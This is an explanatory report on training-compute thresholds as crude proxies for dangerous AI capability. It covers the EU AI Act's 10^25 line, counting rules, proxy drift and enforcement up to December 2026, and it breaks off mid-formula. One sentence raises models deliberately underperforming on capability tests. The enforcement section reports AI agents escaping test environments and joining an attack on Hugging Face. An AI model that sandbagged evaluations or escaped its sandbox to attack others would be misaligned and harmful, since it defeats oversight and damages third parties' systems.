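# Training-compute thresholds as proxies for dangerous AI capability, and how the proxy drifts

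## What a training-compute threshold measures and why lawmakers chose it

A training-compute threshold is a legal cut-off that determines which artificial-intelligence models need special scrutiny, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer whose count exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set one ten times higher, at 10^26.

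Both numbers are proxies for the dangerous capability that worries legislators, meaning ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as serious help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for that ability before the model exists. But a developer can count training operations in advance, and for most of the past decade the models trained with the most operations have usually been the most capable. How well the proxy works depends on proxy drift, the change over time in how much capability a given amount of training compute produces.

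### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, whereas chip speed is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 at that rate would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips running for a little over five weeks. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their rated speed.

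A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The computer processes the corpus as tokens (words or parts of words), compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's attempts and the training algorithm reinforces the successful ones. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions.

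For pre-training there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language models, accordingly uses a factor of six for training and two for inference. The estimate holds up well against published figures. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23; the table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

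Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 as an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which agrees with the compute budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the project. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one.

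A "mixture of experts" model contains many sub-networks but sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula usually counts only the active parameters, because the idle ones require no arithmetic. *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows this practice in a table of estimates for open models.

Developers and regulators also have to agree on which stages to count. A recital of the AI Act adds together the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because researchers had fitted the known relation between compute and performance to pre-training alone, and because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They also argue that fine-tuning added little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics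 model. Those percentages date from mid-2024, before reinforcement learning became a major stage of training.

### From operations to danger

The belief that more operations make a better model rests on scaling laws, regularities that Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020 and that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised in 2022 in work on a model called Chinchilla. Both groups studied test loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The Chinchilla version, as *LLMCarbon* reproduces it, is

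L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where A, B, α, β and E are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more parameters and more tokens, and they shrink slowly. If α were one third, halving the parameter term would take eight times as many parameters. So the law promises steady improvement at a steeply rising price, and it tells a developer how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text.

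Meta used a scaling curve to choose the size of one of its models. Its researchers trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times the largest test budget. The fitted curve gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. Firms that base full training runs on such extrapolations evidently trust compute to predict loss.

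A legislator who uses training compute as a proxy for danger must infer loss from compute, capability from loss, and danger from capability, and each inference can fail in its own way.

The relationship between training compute and loss changes over time. Its constants depend on the architecture, training method and mix of data, and when these improve, the same number of operations yields a lower loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, for both language models and image classifiers. Compute therefore predicts loss well at any one time, but predicting loss across years requires correcting for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given performance requires.

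Loss and capability diverge more abruptly. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, while a capability is success at a particular task, so loss can improve smoothly while the model still fails the task. GPT-3's smaller versions scored near zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers hold that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show gradual progress. They may be right, but this helps a regulator only a little, because for many dangerous tasks only full success matters. Meta had to fit an additional S-shaped curve, using its older Llama 2 models, to convert the probability its models gave to correct answers into benchmark accuracy. Post-training weakens the link between compute and capability further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can be worth 5 to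 20 times the original training compute while using very little compute themselves.

Capability is an imperfect guide to danger, because danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. A model can also be dangerous without general ability. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. Specialised tools like this can take so little compute to train that no practical threshold would cover them.

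Each imperfect step in the chain weakens the link between compute and danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps had a correlation of 0.8, and that each quantity depended only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and danger would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in danger. Nobody has measured the real correlations. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

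### The case for counting anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a law needs a number that is available early enough to act on. Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers plan the number of parameters and training tokens beforehand and can calculate the total compute from them. The law can then require developers to secure a model against theft while it is still being trained. The number should also be simple to compute, hard to dispute, and possible for outsiders to check. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, so they can roughly confirm how much computation a customer bought without seeing the customer's data or code.

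Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures optimistically assume renting an Nvidia H100 chip at $1.80 an hour, and they exclude staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms, but this protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler also report that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles roughly every 2.1 years.

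Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade, because with a fixed architecture and algorithm, a developer who uses fewer operations gets a worse model. Better algorithms do let a developer use fewer, but they consider this the natural progress of the field, not circumvention. That distinction matters for judging a developer's conduct, but it doesn't help a regulator identify dangerous models, because the threshold misses a capable model trained with less compute whatever its developer intended.

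The alternatives have worse defects for this purpose. Evaluators can test capabilities directly, but only once a model exists, and they can show that an ability is present far more easily than that it is absent. A developer can also pick favourable tests, or a model might deliberately underperform. Effective compute restates a training run as the number of operations it would have taken without later algorithmic progress. This would in principle correct for drift, but someone must first choose the performance measure that anchors the conversion, and there is no agreement on which to use. The result is also available only after training and can expose a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now.

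*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving workable instructions for a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. Several AI companies have written policies of this type. Risk thresholds are the best guide in principle but the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk remain unreliable. Compute thresholds are easy to apply but are only a distant proxy for harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold should never determine whether a developer may proceed with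 a risky activity. It should serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, with capability tests deciding what happens next.

### Two aims behind one number

Lawmakers can use the same compute threshold for two different aims. The fixed-level aim is to catch every model above a set level of capability, whenever it is trained. An ability that was alarming in 2023 is presumably still alarming in 2028, unless society has learned to cope with it. The frontier aim is to catch only the most advanced models of the moment, because nobody yet knows what those can do.

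Definitions of "frontier model" have used both a fixed and a moving frontier. In 2023, the British government defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". A later version, which Koessler and colleagues adopt, drops "today's", so the frontier moves as models improve. Heim and Koessler interpret the European law as also targeting a moving frontier.

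A line can err in two ways. Over-inclusion means that it catches models that lack the capability it is meant to find; under-inclusion means that it misses models that have it. Which error a given line commits depends on the aim. Suppose that in some starting year a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations to produce, that the largest training run of the year also uses 10^25, and that lawmakers put the line there. Let algorithms improve at the rate quoted above, a doubling every nine months, and let the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the historical rate that Heim and Koessler report. Three years on, algorithms are 16 times as efficient, so the same ability takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. The largest run uses 6.4 × 10^26. Count as "frontier" anything within a factor of ten of that, and consider three models:

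| Model | Training compute | Has the dangerous ability | At the frontier | Above the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^24 | yes | no | no |
| B | 2 × 10^25 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 6 × 10^26 | yes | yes | yes |

The line is under-inclusive for a lawmaker with the fixed-level aim, because it misses A, and over-inclusive for one with the frontier aim, because it catches B. Moving it cannot satisfy both. Lowering it to 6 × 10^23 brings in A but also many other models far from the frontier. Raising it to 6 × 10^25 correctly drops B for the second lawmaker, but the line then misses both A and B for the first.

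*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from April 2025, gives a median projection of 165 models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. For a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models, most of those would not belong on the list. If the aim is instead to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, a long list is not a problem, provided the models on it have that ability.

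Heim and Koessler recognize that rising efficiency is a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it, and they do not resolve the conflict. Lowering it would keep it matched to the same capability, while raising it would limit the growing cost of oversight as more and smaller developers become able to reach it. They also give reasons for moving the threshold that are unrelated to training methods. For example, better evidence that models above it are harmless would justify raising it.

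### Hooker's objection and the reply that a filter is enough

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came in July 2024 from Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) describes the relation between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Cohere repeats the case for officials in a short policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Because the company has a stake in how such rules turn out, the evidence is worth examining independently.

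Some small models outperform much larger ones. The best score on a public leaderboard among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are by parameter count, but the legal thresholds are set in training operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can take more operations to train than a large model trained on little. *ÜberWeb* puts an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 15 trillion training tokens at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the total for GPT-3, which had over twenty times the parameters. The leaderboard therefore shows that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but it shows less about compute, because some unknown part of the gain came from longer training.

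Hooker also writes that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold for pre-training loss, but that results for particular abilities are mixed. Code generation improves predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills improve erratically. Many reported scaling laws are based on fewer than a hundred data points, each of them a trained model. Yet lawmakers who set a threshold have to predict capabilities several orders of magnitude of compute ahead, where predictions are least reliable. Hooker adds that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another figure.

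The rules also do not clearly settle how to count operations for mixture-of-experts models (Hooker would include every expert, since all of them contribute to the result) or for several separately trained models that work together. Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, can raise the student's ability while adding few training operations. The American order sets a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and this threshold can err in both directions. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without appearing any riskier than its predecessors, while a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data under half of the total.

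Defenders concede most of this but argue that a filter need not measure risk. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a two-stage system in which the threshold determines which models to test and only the test results determine which to restrict. It argues that without a threshold, a government would have to demand expensive evaluations of every new model, which start-ups could not afford. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that where a rule merely requires developers to register or report, a false alarm leads to some unnecessary paperwork. The same crude proxy would be much harder to defend if the rule banned models outright.

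This two-stage approach handles over-inclusion well, because tests can clear a harmless model that crossed the threshold. It does much less about under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never gets tested. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) identifies one way this could happen, which is that extra compute at the time of use might make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it. A law can provide another way to cover such models, as the European one does by letting the Commission designate a model regardless of its compute, but someone has to notice the model first.

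The two camps disagree largely about how fast the relation between compute and risk will change. Heim and Koessler expected it to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model catch up with others pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute. Hooker expected the relation to keep changing too fast for any fixed threshold to track.

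Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover the top 5 to 10 percent of models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures. This would keep the list of covered models short and the threshold up to date. If the index included capability tests, it would also catch some strong small models. But a percentile only ranks models against each other, which suits the aim of overseeing the frontier. Once half of all new models have a dangerous ability, a rule that covers the top tenth will miss most of the models that have it.

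## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, while the compute threshold is fixed. A developer may try to prove that its model does not meet the standard, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, can decide that a model below the threshold belongs with the most advanced.

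The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials apply these rules. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties on model developers took effect. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they matter to developers in practice.

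### From a count to a legal class

The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Providers that release a model's parameters under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk.

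Under Article 51(1), a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute appears only in Article 51(2), as evidence of high-impact capabilities. So a model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and matched the best models in the world would, strictly speaking, already be in the class. Its provider would not have to report it, though, because only the compute count triggers notification for a newly trained model until the Commission adds other indicators.

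A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Because firms allocate their chips before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is below the line must keep tracking compute, because later training can push the model over it.

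Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, together with details such as the architecture and training methods. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because in its view the model still poses the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce. The provider's extra duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is treated as having been in the class since it qualified. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider is told, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the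 facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line as part of the class, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include evaluations of the model's capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the Commission's published questions and answers. Of these, only the evaluations measure ability directly. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. If the provider of a model above the line fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the provider.

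Article 51(3) lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the law gives it, without sending the whole Act back through the legislature. It can also add benchmarks or other indicators. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to make such changes.

On paper, the law can correct both kinds of error. Rebuttal can remove a single over-included model, and designation can add a single under-included one. Raising the threshold removes many models at once, while lowering it or adding an indicator brings many in. Which models count as errors depends on the standard, and the Commission has chosen the frontier aim, stating that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level and that the bar will rise as models improve.

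In the earlier illustration, Model B is above the line but far behind the leaders, so its provider has a good case for rebuttal, and that case gets stronger every year. Model A has the dangerous ability but is below the line and behind the leaders. The Commission could designate it only by finding its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which might be possible if it had very many users but is doubtful on ability alone.

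The Commission judges a rebuttal by whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The provider of a designated model can later apply to have it removed from the class, once it has fallen behind. The guidelines set out no comparable review for a model that entered by crossing the threshold, so a model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission may stay on the list long after it is no longer among the most advanced.

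### What goes into the count

The Act refers to "cumulative" computation, which its recitals (explanatory passages before the articles) say includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as pre-training. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It lists exceptions and says the list may change.

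| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private, including samples it throws away | yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | no |
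| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | no |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

The Commission counts compute that contributes to the model, but not compute that affects it only through what people learned. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the other 90 to find the 10. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, the compute does not count. Compute for an abandoned training run does not count either, unless the developer uses its weights as the starting point for the next run.

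The effect of counting synthetic data depends on how the model is trained. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 3 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic problems and solutions, of which it keeps a tenth, and 2 × 10^24 on further training. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the model over the line. If only the operations spent on the samples it kept counted, the total would be 8.3 × 10^24. On a literal reading, the developer could subtract the whole 3 × 10^24 by publishing the data, since the Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data on the grounds that it may be indistinguishable from other data on the internet.

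Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) foresaw this kind of difficulty in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. They warn that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply technically but evade its purpose. They recommend counting, by default, all compute that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with a clear criterion for anything left out. The Commission's general rule has the same structure.

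The exemption for teacher models is the largest gap in the table, because a student model can get much of its ability from compute that isn't counted toward its total. Most of the compute used in reinforcement learning seems to count. The attempts a model generates to learn from contribute to its capabilities, so the general rule should cover them, but the compute used to train a separate scoring model is excluded.

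The Commission treats all development by the same provider, from the start of the large pre-training run, as work on one model, so compute used after release still counts toward the threshold. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations can therefore cross the line months later if its provider keeps improving it. A different company that improves the model takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

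### Two ways to measure it

A provider may estimate its count from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieved. In one example, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 50% of it on average. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over 23 days on 10,000 chips.

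The other method counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires, by multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For many large language models this reduces to six times parameters times tokens, but the Commission offers that shortcut only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used in every step. For a mixture-of-experts model, the general wording suggests counting only the experts used in each pass, which is the opposite of what Hooker would prefer. The Commission also counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so training in a low-precision format does not lower the count.

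Either estimate may be off by up to 30%. That is a sensible allowance for a figure that a provider calculates in advance, but it means a provider who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Measurement error is still a small problem next to drift, because better algorithms, at the rate quoted earlier, bring a gain of 30% in about three and a half months.

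The Commission lets the provider choose one of the two estimates, but Erben and colleagues would require both from every provider. One is based on records of chip usage and the other on records of the model's design and data, so a large gap between them suggests that something in the declaration is wrong. Erben and colleagues also point out that no standard method exists for comparing counts across different architectures and training methods.

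### The lower line at 10^23

The Act sets no number for deciding which models are general-purpose, so the European Commission supplied one. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission started from a recital that mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and converted that size into compute by looking at eight existing models of roughly that size. Training these models took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, used more compute than one with 3.8 billion because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

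This lower line determines who owes the basic documentation and copyright duties, not which models are dangerous. The Commission calls it "indicative". A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is above the line but is not general-purpose, because it does one thing. In exceptional cases, a model below the line can qualify if it can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality too, and may use benchmarks in future.

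The lower line covers far more models than the upper one. When the guidelines came out, the news site The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the lower level and another 126 that possibly exceeded it. The two lines also use different definitions of compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, training compute includes only the operations that directly contributed to updating its parameters. The broader cumulative count applies when assessing whether a model carries systemic risk.

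### The advice to raise the line

The Joint Research Centre study was one product of a pool of 15 outside experts who worked with the Commission between September 2024 and June 2025. Its editors state that it does not represent the Commission's position. Its main recommendation is to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26. Erben and colleagues argue that 10^25 would catch too many models, including ones from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could examine thoroughly and which is far fewer than the 165 forecast for the end of 2028.

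They reach this position by giving up on the aim of identifying models at a fixed level of capability, which becomes steadily harder as algorithms improve. They argue that using compute to find the largest current projects remains feasible because developers have tended to reinvest their efficiency gains in bigger models.

It suggests that the regulator keep the line current either by tying it to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run, or by reviewing it twice a year. A review would consider how many models the line covers, how much more capable recent models are and how far algorithms have improved. Tying the line to the largest run is simple, but it would exempt increasingly capable models. At the growth rates in the earlier illustration, the line would rise 64-fold in three years while the compute needed for a given ability fell 16-fold. Developers could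 then reach a dangerous ability that first appeared just above the original line with about a thousandth of the compute at which scrutiny began.

The study's argument from past data rests on pre-training, where a comparison of 231 language models shows a clear trend toward better prediction with more compute. It reports that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has since weakened because some models now gain ability from computation during use, developers train on data generated by other models, and newer methods let a model learn from its own attempts, which is closer to using a model than to training it in the old sense. The experts add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Since the study was finished in 2025, its recommendations may become outdated in the same way.

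The Commission has not followed the study on several points, including the number. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator three times: when they commit their chips, typically three to four weeks before training, when training ends, and when the model is final. They admit that the first report reveals little about risk, because no model exists yet. It mainly gives the regulator time to prepare. They also openly treat the regulator's capacity as a legitimate reason for moving the line, so which models legally count as "most advanced" would depend partly on how many people the regulator employs.

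### Checking what providers declare

Everything so far assumes that the declared number is true. Erben and colleagues distinguish false declarations from undeclared training runs. To check a declaration, a regulator can compare the two estimates or ask the cloud company that rented out the chips. To find undeclared runs, it could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks must, or it could keep a register of big computing clusters and their owners. Protecting whistleblowers would help with both.

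Their most interesting proposal is that officials should investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Under proxy drift, this test will often flag honest developers with better methods, so it is a poor way to catch false reports. But the Commission ought to consider designating any model that performs like the leaders with less compute than the line requires. The same check would therefore help find models that the threshold misses, whether or not their developers reported compute truthfully.

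The Commission's limited powers restrict most of the other checks. According to the study, it is unclear whether the Act gives officials any right to cloud companies' data, and those companies are likely to resist sharing it on grounds of client confidentiality. Many of the methods also need cooperation from other governments, because chips and developers are spread around the world. The experts conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

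### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10^25 operations. In August 2026, the European Commission's help desk for the Act listed it among the provisions the Commission may change, but mentioned no change. The guidelines also seem to be the original ones. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025. The matching day and month suggest that Mondaq's year is a mistake.

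Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Its best-known provisions postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the regulation does not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models. Those have applied since August 2025, and as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes, the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

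There is also no public sign that the Commission has used the correcting powers in Article 51, although it has been able to accept rebuttals and designate models since August 2025. It could have accepted a rebuttal without publicity, because it must protect business secrets in the file, but the designation of a well-known model below the line would be harder to miss. So the claim that European law can repair both errors rests on the wording of the Act, not on any publicly known use of these powers.

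Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not publish their names, and a request does not establish that a company has broken the law. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the small Spanish site TIC's en la Web, describes two parallel tracks,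 one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency.

The Commission sent a second round of questions on 6 November, this time only to OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in which the companies' AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), officials were still analysing the answers to the first round, and Virkkunen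 said formal investigations were a possible next step.

These steps concern how providers behave once their models are under supervision, and none of those reported so far depended on whether a model was above or below 10^25 operations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) records criticism of the slow pace and the staffing of enforcement. Providers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which would cover Llama 3.1 405B.

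In November, three civil-society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to the Union's heads of government about the same weakness that the Joint Research Centre's experts had described. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they asked the Union to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the compute figures that determine which models enter the class.

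## GPT-4 and the falling cost of matching it

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, though OpenAI has never published a figure. That is twice the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so GPT-4 would have been in the systemic-risk class had the Act applied at the time. GPT-4 is a convenient reference point because many later models match it and researchers have tried to estimate how much compute that takes. If the amount falls fast, new models as capable as GPT-4 will soon fall below the threshold.

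### Where the savings come from

Researchers usually call these savings algorithmic progress, although better algorithms are only part of the story.

One of the best-understood gains came from changing how developers split a training budget between parameters and text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 38. The work on Chinchilla, which came between the two, showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that the corrected split cuts the compute needed for a given test loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models.

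The change in architecture gave a larger gain. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017 that displaced recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Ho, Besiroglu and their co-authors estimate that a recurrent network would need about 7 times as much compute to match a transformer's performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 46.

Optimisation, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, has improved too. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989 at its original size and cut its error rate by 60% using a modern optimiser and other newer training techniques.

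Better training data may be the biggest factor in these efficiency gains. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, argues this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026. If methods had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, yet the two designs do not look that different. The training text changed much more. Developers once used raw web pages. They now filter them, adjust the mix and add text that other models have written, often aimed at the tasks they want the model to do well. Ho is not sure that better data explains the size of the gains, because some studies try to exclude models trained on such text and still find very fast progress.

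### Three estimates of the rate

The 2024 paper starts from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumes that, as methods improve, each parameter and each token does the work of more than one. It defines effective quantities

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

where Y is the model's publication date, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are yearly growth rates. The researchers chose a and b so that the law best predicted the test loss of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. They found a halving time of 8.4 months, or a fall of about 2.7 times a year, which most people round to three. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to between 6 and 1.8 times a year.

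This historical rate covers pre-training but not post-training. It also assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The figure is still the standard one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of roughly two to six times a year.

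Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale on which GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

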